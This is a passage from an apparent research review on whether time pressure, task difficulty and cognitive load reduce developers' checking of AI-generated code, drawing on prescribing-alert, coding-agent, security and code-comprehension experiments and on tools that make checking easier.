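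Before AI, a deadline could lead people both to write worse code and to check it less. A deadline doesn't itself make a language model's code worse, although a vague request from a hurried developer may. When code is generated, most of the harm from time pressure should therefore come from hurried checking. A team used to meeting deadlines with AI may not notice this, because the code still arrives on time and looks polished.

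Time pressure may also affect how demanding the work feels. Kuutila and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers with a time limit reported a heavier workload on NASA-TLX and failed more often at a simultaneous second task. By contrast, the freelancers in the study by Padmakumar and colleagues reported almost the same mental demand whether they had one hour or four. They may have kept the demand down by doing less of the work themselves, so the similar ratings don't rule out an effect of the deadline.

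It is less clear whether time pressure does more harm on complex tasks. The earlier review by Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2017), *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions*, describes an auditing experiment in which time pressure hurt performance more on the more complex of two tasks. In the database experiment, however, the drop in correct answers was significant for the simple task but not for the complex one.

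## Do harder tasks and heavier cognitive load reduce checking?

Many people expect developers to check generated code less on hard tasks because the task already fills their working memory. This explanation holds only if hard tasks raise cognitive load and higher load reduces checking, and either claim could be false even if the other is true.

### Hard to write, hard to check, or long

Some code, like the sudoku solver mentioned earlier, is hard to write but easy to check. A developer can have the AI write most of it and still find out quickly whether it is right.

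Other code is short but hard to check. One example is an assertion, a statement that must be true at a certain point in a program, which programmers use to catch faults. For `merge_bookings`, an assistant might suggest the assertion that no two bookings in the result overlap. This is true of every result the function returns, including the one that wrongly frees the room for the afternoon. To notice that the assertion misses this fault, a developer has to think of what else should be true, such as that every booked hour is still booked. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged poorly, and with too much confidence, whether generated assertions about functions were correct and complete.

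Tests can make such code easier to check. Some students in the study by Saghi and colleagues asked the model for thorough test cases to expose corner cases they had overlooked. This works only if the tests include the right case, and a model that missed the case of one booking inside another when it wrote the function may also leave it out of the tests.

Long output is also hard to check, even when the code is simple. Fourteen files of basic form fields can take a developer hours to read. In the cost-benefit rule, length mostly increases the effort of a check, whereas subtle code lowers the chance that a check finds the fault. Code that is only hard to write doesn't necessarily do either, although the model may get it wrong more often. Researchers may call a task "complex" for any of these reasons, so results that seem to conflict may be about different kinds of difficulty.

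### Harder tasks also make the model fail more

Language models make more mistakes on hard tasks, which changes how often developers accept generated code even if they check it equally well. So acceptance rates are an unreliable way to compare checking on easy and hard tasks. Suppose a developer accepts all correct code and catches exactly half of the faulty code, whatever the task. The numbers below are invented.

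| Out of 100 pieces of code | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 90 | 60 |
| Faulty and caught | 5 | 20 |
| Faulty and accepted | 5 | 20 |
| Overall acceptance rate | 95% | 80% |
| Share of faulty code accepted | 50% | 50% |

This developer checks equally well on easy and hard tasks, as the last row shows. The acceptance rate makes them look more careful on hard tasks, while the number of faults that get through makes them look four times as careless. Even the comparison in the last row is fair only if the faults are equally easy to find in easy and hard code, which they usually aren't. An experimenter can avoid both problems by planting similar faults in each.

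Complacency means checking less than the failure rate warrants, so developers can be complacent even if they check as much as before. For example, if the model fails four times as often on hard tasks, a developer who spends ten minutes checking every task is probably checking the hard ones too little.

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) shows how hard such outcomes are to interpret. Programmers fixed bugs of varying difficulty, some with a language model and some without. The model helped with one of the harder bugs, but nobody who used it finished the hardest. Overall, the programmers without AI fixed more bugs correctly and submitted fewer wrong fixes. The model may have given bad advice, or the programmers may have failed to check for errors they could have caught, and the number of correct fixes doesn't show which. A current model might well fix the hardest bug too,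 which would change the results even if people checked its advice no differently.

In ordinary work, developers also choose which tasks to hand over. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), eleven participants said they were more comfortable giving a model tasks that were less critical, less complex or easy to verify. One said they would rather write a function themselves if it had to work in a certain way. Seven others asked for smaller pieces of code at a time. The hard tasks that developers do give to AI are therefore not a random sample of hard tasks. They may be the ones developers feel able to check, or the ones they have no idea how to do themselves.

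### What programmers have done on harder tasks

A good test would give programmers tasks of different difficulty, plant comparable faults in the generated code, and record what they check. Such experiments seem to be very rare. In *The Comprehension Gap*, ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one said of the second task, "tests pass, zap, done". These admissions don't show whether the same people would have checked more carefully on a harder task.

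Two experiments discussed earlier come fairly close to testing this, though neither involved generated code. People accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones, while the Chalmers reviewers gave the most extra attention to the longest of the passages labelled as AI-written. These results point in different directions.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, had students read code of different lengths with an AI assistant to explain it. In written answers afterwards, some said they had trusted the explanations because the code was fairly simple. With more complex code, they compared the explanation with their own reading. One trusted the model fully only if its interpretation matched their own reading and they were "semi-confident" in that reading. These answers fit the view that demanding work gets more scrutiny. But the Chalmers participants'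 accounts of their own reviewing were unreliable, and there is no particular reason to think these students' accounts were more accurate.

### Prescribing medicines with faulty alerts

The closest proper test comes from medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe medicines for nine imaginary patients. The students received a short history and a list of medicines to prescribe for each patient. Each list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient, which the students were supposed to leave out. The researchers rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

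The prescribing software gave correct alerts for some patients, faulty alerts for others and no alerts for the rest. When the alerts were faulty, the software did not flag the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. Students could look up any medicine in a standard reference built into the software. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always double-check them.

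Simple scenarios had three medicines and three other facts, such as an allergy or a test result. Complex ones had eight medicines and nine other facts. If any medicine could clash with any other medicine or fact, a simple scenario has 12 pairs to consider and a complex one has 100. Every list contained exactly one dangerous medicine, and the faulty alerts went wrong in the same way in both kinds of scenario. The software therefore did not fail more often when the task was harder, which removes the main problem with comparing acceptance rates.

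| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine, no alerts | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| Missed it, correct alerts | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| Missed it, faulty alerts | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Left out the safe medicine after a false warning | 69.2% | 64.2% |

Faulty alerts did a great deal of harm, and complexity made almost no difference to how much. The small differences with faulty alerts were in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected (*p* = 0.46 for missed errors and 0.35 for false warnings). Over-reliance was severe even though the students had no deadline and no second task.

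Lyell and colleagues suspect that they did not vary complexity enough. Students without alerts missed nearly half of the errors in both kinds of scenario, so the complex ones can't have been much harder to get right. But students found the complex scenarios significantly more demanding, so complexity raised load in this experiment without increasing over-reliance.

The software also recorded when students opened the reference. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) used these records to measure how much the students checked. Among those who opened the reference, reading it took up 33.6% of the time spent on simple scenarios but only 19.5% of the time spent on complex ones. The percentage would fall even if students read the reference for just as long, because entering the eight prescriptions in a complex scenario takes longer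 than entering the three in a simple one.

The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simple scenario and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a complex one. At those percentages, students read the reference for roughly 55 seconds in a simple scenario and 63 seconds in a complex one, or about 18 seconds for each of three medicines compared with 8 seconds for each of eight. The medians include students who never opened the reference, so the real figures may differ, but students seem to have spread a similar amount of reading over many more medicines in the complex scenarios.

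Participants were about as likely to open the entry for the dangerous medicine in complex scenarios as in simple ones, which may be why they didn't miss more errors in the complex scenarios. Similarly, a code reviewer who reads a long change quickly but still opens the file that matters might not miss more errors.

However, with faulty alerts, 46% of participants opened the entry that would have revealed the error but still missed it, compared with 35% when there were no alerts. Researchers call this looking without seeing. Measuring code review by which files a reviewer opened may therefore overstate how well the code was checked.

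### Lower load among those who missed errors

In a separate analysis of the same experiment, published in 2018 and summarised in the 2019 paper, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera found that students who missed the dangerous medicine had significantly lower cognitive load than those who caught it. If people missed errors because overload exhausted their attention, we would expect the opposite. There was no such difference between students who obeyed a false warning and those who didn't.

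This counts against the simplest version of the attention view, because the students who missed errors apparently had spare attention that they did not use. Lyell and colleagues call them "cognitive misers", people who prefer quick, adequate thinking to slower, more accurate thinking. That is close to the cost-benefit view, although a cognitive miser need not weigh anything up consciously.

The result is limited evidence that load affects checking, because checking itself adds load. A student who opens eight entries and compares each one with the patient's history will probably have a higher load than a student who accepts the list. Low load may therefore result from not checking rather than cause it. In programming too, even if overload reduces checking, the load added by careful checking could hide that effect.

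*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Tang and colleagues on how developers validate and repair generated code. Developers who knew that the code came from AI did better but also had a higher workload, seemingly because they put more effort into looking for errors. This suggested that people check AI-written code more carefully when they know AI wrote it, but the mixed results of the later Chalmers experiment make that less certain.

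To find out whether load reduces checking, a researcher has to add load from outside the task, for instance by having people remember a list of words while they review code. Lyell and colleagues did something somewhat similar in some simple scenarios. They interrupted students who were reading the reference and had them calculate a dose from three facts held in memory. The interruptions made no significant difference to errors. But each interruption ended before the student went back to prescribing, so the student had more attention available than during the calculation, and the half-finished list was still on the screen as a reminder.

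In the flight simulator, by contrast, the competing tasks went on the whole time, and people became much worse at catching failures. A second task that needs attention may be more harmful than a difficult first one, perhaps because someone who puts more effort into a difficult task is still attending to what they have to check.

Other experiments suggest that the kind of difficulty matters. Lyell and colleagues describe a study by Bailey and Scerbo in which people monitored a system for dangerous readings. The easy version marked the danger zone on dials. The hard version showed only numbers, so people had to remember the critical values for four types of reading. They monitored less well in the hard version, which made each check harder, whereas the complex prescribing scenarios mostly added more to check. In an experiment by Goddard and colleagues, family doctors made less accurate decisions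 on harder cases when they had no advice, but difficulty did not affect how often they followed wrong advice.

The prescribing experiment is still very different from code review. The students were inexperienced, no patient could come to harm, and they had a reference with a clear answer to every question. A developer has to work out what `merge_bookings` should do when a phone call falls inside a longer booking, because no handbook lists the answer.

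### Timing responses to a vibration

An AI assistant might keep hard tasks from causing high cognitive load by taking over some of the thinking. White and colleagues tested this with 20 computer science students at Colorado State University. They measured load while the students were reading, instead of only asking about it afterwards.

Each student wore a small motor on the shoulder or arm that vibrated every three to five seconds, and pressed a button on their thumb whenever they felt a vibration. Researchers have long used this method to study distracted driving. The more attention the main task takes, the longer people take to respond. If someone responds in 400 milliseconds while reading simple code and in 445 while reading something else, the second task is probably taking more of their attention.

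Students read six pieces of Java, two each of about 30, 45 and 70 lines. For one piece of each length, they could ask Gemini, Google's chat assistant, any questions on a second screen. They then answered four multiple-choice questions about the code without using Gemini and rated their workload on NASA-TLX. Typing could interfere with pressing the button, so the researchers removed responses made during typing.

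| | Effect of having the assistant |
|---|---|
| Response time overall | 11.2% slower (*p* < 0.001) |
| While reading the code | 12.7% slower |
| During the quiz, without the assistant | 6.9% slower |
| NASA-TLX rating | No significant change (*p* = 0.180) |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 3.22 with the assistant, 3.23 without |

Using Gemini seems to have added to students' cognitive load. White and colleagues explain that students had to write questions, read the answers and decide whether to believe them, as well as understand the code. The time limits may have made this worse. Students had at most four to six minutes for each piece of code with or without Gemini, so those who used it had more to read in the same time.

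Higher load is not necessarily bad, since some of it presumably came from students comparing the explanation with the code, as they should. The quiz scores don't show whether it helped, because students got full marks on about half of the pieces of code, which left little room for improvement. A harder quiz might have shown a benefit or a harm.

About a quarter of the students let the explanations replace reading the code. One wrote, "I then almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code". Another, who found the answers long, thought they had missed vital information that the code would have given them. White and colleagues did not report whether these students had a lower load than those who compared the explanations with their own reading, as the prescribing results would suggest.

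It is also unclear why students were still slower during the quiz, when the assistant was gone. White and colleagues think the students had built a weaker understanding of the code and had to work harder to answer. Tiredness from the more demanding reading phase could also have slowed them, since the quiz followed immediately. Developers could recover from tiredness with a break, but they would have to reread the code to fix a weak understanding of it.

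Load did not rise steadily with code length. Without the assistant, students responded fastest when reading the medium-length code. White and colleagues had kept all the code free of unfamiliar features, so a 70-line piece was not necessarily much harder to follow than a 30-line piece. The assistant slowed responses at every length, by 8.9% for the shortest code, 15.2% for the medium and 9.5% for the longest. The larger figure for medium-length code reflects how easy students found it without help.

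### Why people may not notice the extra load

The students' ratings did not reflect the extra load. The paper's title, *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, slightly overstates the result, because the students did not rate the work as easier with the assistant. With only 20 students, a small rise in the ratings could also have fallen short of statistical significance. But there is good reason to expect ratings to miss some of the load.

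People rate a task from memory after finishing it. An assistant removes some effort that people notice, such as being stuck on a confusing loop. It also adds small efforts that are easy to forget, such as glancing back at the code to find the line an explanation refers to, or wondering whether to believe a sentence. White and colleagues argue that people are unaware of much of this added effort. A student who asks about `merge_bookings` gets a fluent, pleasant explanation and may not notice the effort of keeping it in mind while searching for the line it describes.

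Developers' general impressions of how AI affects their mental effort can also differ from their ratings of particular tasks. Before a 2025 study, software developers at SAP, a business software company, tended to agree that AI reduced their mental effort, with an average of 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 5 (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*). During the study, the same group gave higher load ratings to tasks they did with AI than to tasks they did without it. A general impression may depend mostly on the times AI saved tedious work, while a rating made straight after a task also reflects the prompts that went wrong.

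People who are under strain but don't feel it have no reason to slow down, take a break or ask a colleague to look at the code. In the study by Padmakumar and colleagues, freelancers with one hour and those with four reported nearly the same mental demand, but if such ratings miss some load, the hurried group may have been under more strain than they reported.

### Load on ordinary working days

The higher ratings come from *Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the SAP developers' normal work in spring 2025. Over several days, 21 developers at two sites in California recorded each task, how long it took, whether they used generative AI, and their cognitive load on a scale from 1 to 7. They could choose the tool, but the researchers encouraged them to use one for at least an hour a day.

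Developers rated their load about one point higher on tasks with AI than on tasks of the same type and length without it. They rated development work, such as coding and debugging, about 0.6 points above meetings and other collaboration, and 1.4 points above other activities such as administration. Each extra minute added 0.007 points, or about 0.4 points per hour.

The study does not establish that AI caused the extra load. Two coding tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty, and developers may have turned to AI for the harder one. A developer who spends 50 minutes fixing a known bug by hand and 50 minutes using Copilot on a bug nobody understands would have a higher load with Copilot, even if it made the second bug easier to fix.

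The same developers also did shorter tasks under supervision, including writing, debugging and testing small pieces of Java. These come closest to comparing types of assigned task. Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI*, found that developers rated their workload lower when they made moderate use of either Copilot's editor suggestions or its chat than when they worked without Copilot. The benefit shrank when they used Copilot heavily or used both features for the same task. Developers chose how much to use it, so heavy use may partly have been a sign that they were struggling.

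AI may therefore lighten the load on small, self-contained tasks but may not do so on everyday work. One likely reason is that a developer can judge a small Java function by itself but has to fit everyday code into a larger program. Seven of the developers complained about inaccurate results, including on complex topics, and inaccurate output requires more checking and repeated prompting. Copilot has changed a great deal since then. Its chat was set to answer questions by default in the supervised tasks, whereas developers now often give an agent the whole job. They may prompt less, but they also have more finished code to understand at once.

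The developers wore wristbands that recorded their heart rate, skin temperature and sweating. Of eleven measures, only variation in skin temperature helped to explain the developers' own ratings of their load once the researchers had taken the task and the use of AI into account, and it helped only slightly. The researchers judged the measures by how well they matched these ratings, so we can't tell from the data whether the wristbands picked up strain that the developers didn't notice or simply measured load badly on a busy day.

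### Brain activity while writing code

Burelli and colleagues found signs of the opposite effect when people wrote code instead of reading it. In their study, 60 computer science students in Bari and Copenhagen did two Java tasks, one with ChatGPT and one without, and had 20 minutes for each. One task was to program a device to connect to its preferred network, and the other was to program a simple online shop. The researchers gave the instructions mainly as diagrams so that students couldn't simply paste them into the chat.

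The students wore sensors that recorded their brain activity, and a camera tracked their eyes. As mental demand rises, theta brain waves tend to get stronger and alpha waves weaker, so the ratio of theta to alpha goes up. This ratio was lower with ChatGPT during the first task. During the second, students blinked more with ChatGPT, and people blink less when they concentrate on reading. Both results suggest that students were less mentally engaged when they had AI. Undergraduates and more advanced students did not differ in this.

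The evidence is only suggestive. Each sign appeared in only one of the two tasks, and with so many measurements a few differences could arise by chance. The researchers found no difference in heart rate or sweating between working with and without AI, although they had those measurements only from Bari. Students might also blink more while waiting for the AI's answer without checking it any less carefully.

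The Colorado and Bari–Copenhagen results can be reconciled because the students did different tasks. In Colorado, students worked with existing code, and the assistant gave them something extra to read. In the other experiment, students had to write code, and ChatGPT could do much of that for them. An assistant may therefore reduce the work of writing code but add to the work of understanding it. Developers who review an agent's changes do much more understanding than writing, so the Colorado result is probably the better guide for them, even though those students read at most 70 lines.

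Lower engagement would also be consistent with the low cognitive load of the prescribing students who missed errors. But Burelli and colleagues did not measure checking separately, so their students may have been less engaged only because they had less to type when using ChatGPT.

### How well each step holds up

Harder tasks fairly reliably increase cognitive load when they involve relating many facts to one another. The medical students found the complex scenarios more demanding, and the SAP developers' ratings were highest for development work. Length alone raises load less reliably, as the medium-length Java code showed. AI assistance does not reliably remove the load, and it may add to it for people trying to understand existing code.

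The evidence that load reduces checking is much weaker. The best of it comes from the flight simulator study, where the load came from competing tasks. When the task itself was more complex, the medical students read less about each medicine but did not miss more errors, and those who did miss errors had lower load than those who did not. White and colleagues and Burelli and colleagues measured load in programmers but did not count how many faults they accepted, so neither experiment can show whether load reduces checking in code review.

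If the same pattern holds for code, a developer who reviews a hard change with nothing else to do may be safer than one who reviews an easy change while monitoring two agents.

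## Which faults are missed, and what restores checking

Dissanayake and colleagues followed their 12 interviews with an experiment that counted the faults people missed in a coding agent's work. They did not vary time pressure or cognitive load, so the results can't show whether either makes people miss more faults. But they recorded participants' actions in enough detail to tell where each failed check went wrong.

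### Six functions from a coding agent

Interviewees described staying busy with an AI tool without judging what it produced. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user mostly replied with things like "this did not work, fix this". Another scrolled through YouTube while an agent worked. A third began checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". These interviews shaped the experiment, as the researchers wanted to know whether people would check without such a jolt, and how long the effect of one would last.

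Thirty-six people, most with intermediate Python skills, were asked to have an agent write six short functions of the kind a gym might use. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a silent defect but passed the supplied checks, and in the remaining two it failed the checks, with the problem noted in a comment. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

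Participants caught and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied enormously from task to task.

| Task | Silent defect | Caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Also merges classes that only touch | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min |
| List who attended each class | Leaves out people who have already attended another class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min |
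| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min |
| Merge duplicate tags | Goes back to treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min |
| Add up each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min |

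The hardest defect to catch was in a function much like `merge_bookings`. Suppose a room has one class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11. The task required these to stay separate, but the agent's code used `<=` where it needed `<`, so it returned a single class from 9 to 11. The same `<=` is correct in `merge_bookings`, which should join bookings that touch. The code alone doesn't show which version is right, so the reader has to remember the requirement and connect it to one character. Running the function on two overlapping classes would not reveal the defect, because the result would be correct.

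The missing refunds were easier to find, perhaps because the task mentioned refunds by name. Anyone who tried a charge with an equal refund would see that the total was not zero. Participants spent less time on that task than on merging classes, so extra time can't explain why the missing refunds were easier to find.

### Where the checking went wrong

Hardly anyone simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required checks. Here is what happened in the 43 cases where the defect survived:

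| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Looked into a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

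In most of these cases, the participant's check was very unlikely to find the fault. Rerunning an example that already gives the right answer will give it again, however carefully someone does it. One participant did better by noticing that "The supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior" and testing that behavior. Another instead had the agent write tests and ran them, which helps only if the tests cover the faulty case.

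The five participants who missed the evidence in front of them looked at it without taking it in, as did some of the medical students in the prescribing experiment.

These results fit the first two views only loosely. Participants had one short function to look at, so there is little reason to think they were overloaded. However, the paper does not compare the NASA-TLX workload ratings they gave after each task for caught and missed defects. One participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort, as the cost-benefit view would predict. But many others made an effort and checked the wrong thing. They may have needed an idea of what could be wrong more than they needed attention or motivation.

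Skill seems to have helped. Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Confidence and time

Participants usually did not realize when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on the class-merging task, where one person in 12 caught the defect, was almost the same as for the tasks overall.

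Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. People may be able to tell when they are being less careful than usual. But they gave the rating after finishing the task, so finding the defect could itself have made them feel more thorough.

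Tasks in which participants resolved the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. Noticing a defect itself lengthens a task, because the developer then has to fix the code and test it again, so this difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped the other participants. To test that, researchers would have to control how much time people get. Participants who resolved the defect also spent a larger share of the time without typing (62% against 43%), and may have been reading and thinking. Gaze and heart rate did not differ reliably between tasks with resolved and unresolved defects.

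### Finding faults in code one did not write

A developer who wrote a function by hand may find its faults more easily because they remember why each part is there. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes a test of this at the University of Rostock with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with an AI chat. For a third method, they only read the description. They did not know they would see the code again.

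The experimenter then put four faults into each method the participant had produced, for instance by changing a plus to a minus or a number by one. The unfamiliar third method had five faults. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code.

| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
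| Seconds per fault found, adjusted for task, order and skill | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Found faults that people said they remembered | 59.3% | 34.3% | n/a |

People who work with AI therefore seem to understand the resulting code less well than code they wrote alone, but much better than a stranger's. Programming took about 14.5 minutes with AI and almost 25 without, while looking for the faults took only half a minute longer with AI. The missed faults matter more than the time saved, since an undetected fault can waste far more than ten minutes.

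Participants did not spend the saved time on extra checking. Before submitting their code, 27 ran the supplied tests when they had used AI and 25 when they had not. A deadline can't explain this, because each person could decide when to submit.

The experiment's results probably apply more to inserted faults than to faults a model makes itself. Someone who remembers writing a plus will notice if it has been changed to a minus, but memory doesn't help with `merge_bookings`, because the wrong line was there from the start.

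In an unplanned analysis, people also took longer to find faults if more of their final code came from the model and if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. They may have understood less because they delegated so much, or delegated so much because they were less interested. The paper cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent remembered and understood much less of their own code than those who used a chatbot.

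### Learning to recognise faults

Relying on AI may also leave a developer less able to find faults later. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

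The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (*p* = 0.010) and was not significantly faster. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with the assistant and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Developers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to recognise them.

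How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal, though the groups were tiny. The four who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Four people who kept asking the assistant to find faults or confirm that their code was right had the lowest average score, 24%, and were also the slowest. Weaker programmers may simply have needed more of that help, but asking an assistant to check code also gives a developer little practice in checking.

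### Code that works but isn't secure

Security flaws are often silent defects because the program still works for ordinary users. Suppose a function adds a student's name to a database by pasting it into a command. It works for "Maria", but an attacker can type a command instead of a name. This is called SQL injection, and tests with names like "Maria" won't reveal it.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave this task and four others to 47 people, mostly students. Of the 47, 33 could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex. In that group, 36% wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without the assistant. People with the assistant also produced fewer secure solutions when they had to encrypt text, sign a message or restrict access to a folder. Results were mixed on the fifth task, which was written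 in C.

The study's evidence for an overall effect is weaker than its title suggests. Only 14 people worked without the assistant, so 7% of that group is one person. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and controlled for experience and training, the difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.056). Codex is also long out of date, so the study can't show how often current models write insecure code.

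The results on confidence have held up better over time. On every task, people with the assistant were more likely to think their code was secure. One participant got code for signing messages that worked but was insecure. They added a missing import, wrote tests to see whether the function worked, and submitted it when the tests passed. They checked more than many developers would, but they never tested whether the code was secure. Many of the cases that Dissanayake and colleagues recorded also involved checking for the wrong thing.

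### Giving people less to read

If developers miss faults because their attention runs out, smaller changes and less text should help. A direct test would give some developers one large change and others the same code, with the same faults, in small pieces. The evidence so far is much less direct. The Rostock participants who asked for small pieces of code at a time thought it helped them, but nobody compared their results with the other participants' results. The same paper cites a study by Chou and colleagues in which 16 people saw an agent's project as a diagram. They paid more attention to how the project's parts fitted together, but this doesn't show that they found more faults.

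Adding text can raise the load, as it seems to have done for the Colorado students who had an assistant to explain code.

Keeping changes small may not be enough on its own. Participants in the agent experiment had a single function to check and still missed most of the silent defects. Splitting a 2,000-line change into 40 pieces gives reviewers a better chance of reading everything. But if one piece describes the requirement that two classes must stay separate and another contains the comparison, splitting the change could hide the connection.

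### Making the right check cheap

On the cost-benefit view, a check becomes worthwhile when it takes less effort or finds more faults. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, try to achieve both with a method called TiCoder. The tool asks the developer about examples before it shows any code:

1. The developer describes the function they want.
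2. A language model writes several versions of it, along with a set of possible tests.
3. The tool runs every test on every version.
4. It picks the test that best divides the versions and asks the developer whether the expected result is right.
5. It discards the versions that conflict with the answer, and may then ask about another test.
6. It shows the remaining versions, together with the tests the developer approved.

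For `merge_bookings`, the tool might ask whether bookings for 9–17 and 10–11 should become 9–17. If the developer says yes, the tool discards every version that returns 9–11. The question takes a few seconds to answer, and the developer does not have to think of the case or find the faulty line.

To choose a test, the tool scores each one by counting the versions that pass and the versions that fail, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. If five versions pass and five fail, the score is 5/5 = 1, and either answer will remove half of them. If nine pass and one fails, the score is 1/9, or about 0.11. If all ten pass or all ten fail, the score is zero.

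If the model makes the same mistake in all ten versions, the test that would expose it scores zero and goes to the bottom of the list, so the method works best on requirements that the model gets right some of the time. The method also relies on the developer knowing the right answer, and Fakhoury and colleagues accept that it may not suit tests that need a complicated set-up.

Fifteen programmers who tried this approach were significantly more likely to judge generated code correctly than when they used an ordinary assistant, and they reported significantly less cognitive load. In a larger trial, a program replaced the human participants and answered the questions using a known correct solution. Within five questions, the share of the models' first answers that were correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. Developers should expect a smaller gain because they will sometimes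 answer wrongly, and newer models have less room to improve on such short problems.

The result is encouraging for anyone who wants better checking, but we can't use it to decide which view is right. Answering a question about one example takes less effort and less attention than reading a function, so it would help both people who have run out of attention and people who don't want to make the effort. It would also help the many participants in the agent experiment who were willing to check but had no relevant test.

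### Making people stop and think

Other researchers have made it harder to accept an answer quickly. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which push people to think about a problem before or while they get help from an AI. In one version, people had to click to see the AI's help, and in another they had to wait 30 seconds. In the study where people prescribed medicines to aliens, some had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, which works in a similar way.

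These devices reduced over-reliance, but people disliked them, and overall performance did not seem to improve. Performance may not have improved because people who become more suspicious of an AI reject some of its good answers along with the bad ones. In a 2025 experiment by de Jong and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw only part of an AI's explanation, but were more accurate overall when they saw all of it.

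In programming, missing a fault usually does more harm than doubting correct code. Forcing people to pause may therefore be worthwhile even if they make as many mistakes overall, as long as they miss fewer faults.

An experiment in Aalborg, Denmark, tried this in a real coding tool, giving 38 software engineering students 25 minutes for a set of Python tasks. Half used the normal version of GitHub Copilot. The others had to type out Copilot's suggestions instead of accepting them with a key, and their editor highlighted any code they pasted from the AI. An AI also commented on their code line by line. The two groups did not differ significantly in cognitive load, confidence, frustration or the number of tasks they completed.

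Most students overlooked the highlighting and the comments. Many noticed the typing, which some found frustrating and others thought would be useful for learning. Some admitted using the AI's code first and trying to understand it only if it didn't compile.

With 19 students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. It also recorded whether the code compiled but did not count silent defects, so it can't show whether the changes helped people find faults. Typing out `merge_bookings` would at least make a student look at the seventh line, but a student can copy a line accurately without asking what it does. The students' habit of ignoring the comments fits the attention view, since people in a hurry are unlikely to want more to read.

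### Asking for security

Raising the stakes is harder to study, because an experimenter can't let a customer's data leak. Explicitly requiring secure code is a mild substitute. In earlier experiments on password storage, developers rarely protected passwords unless told to. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated those experiments in *The AI tool can't make it any worse* to see whether AI had changed the results.

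In the larger of the two studies, 80 freelance developers built a registration page in 2024. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 20 and scored the security of each developer's first version from 0 to 7.

| Instruction | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 |
| Store the password securely | 4.0 |
| Use an AI tool and store the password securely | 3.3 |

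One sentence about security made a large and significant difference, whether or not developers were told to use AI. Of the 40 developers who did not get that sentence, 32 stored passwords as plain text in their first version, compared with nine of the 40 who did. When the researchers asked these 41 developers to store the passwords securely, 35 sent in a new version, so most of them knew how to do it, or could find out quickly, once they knew it mattered.

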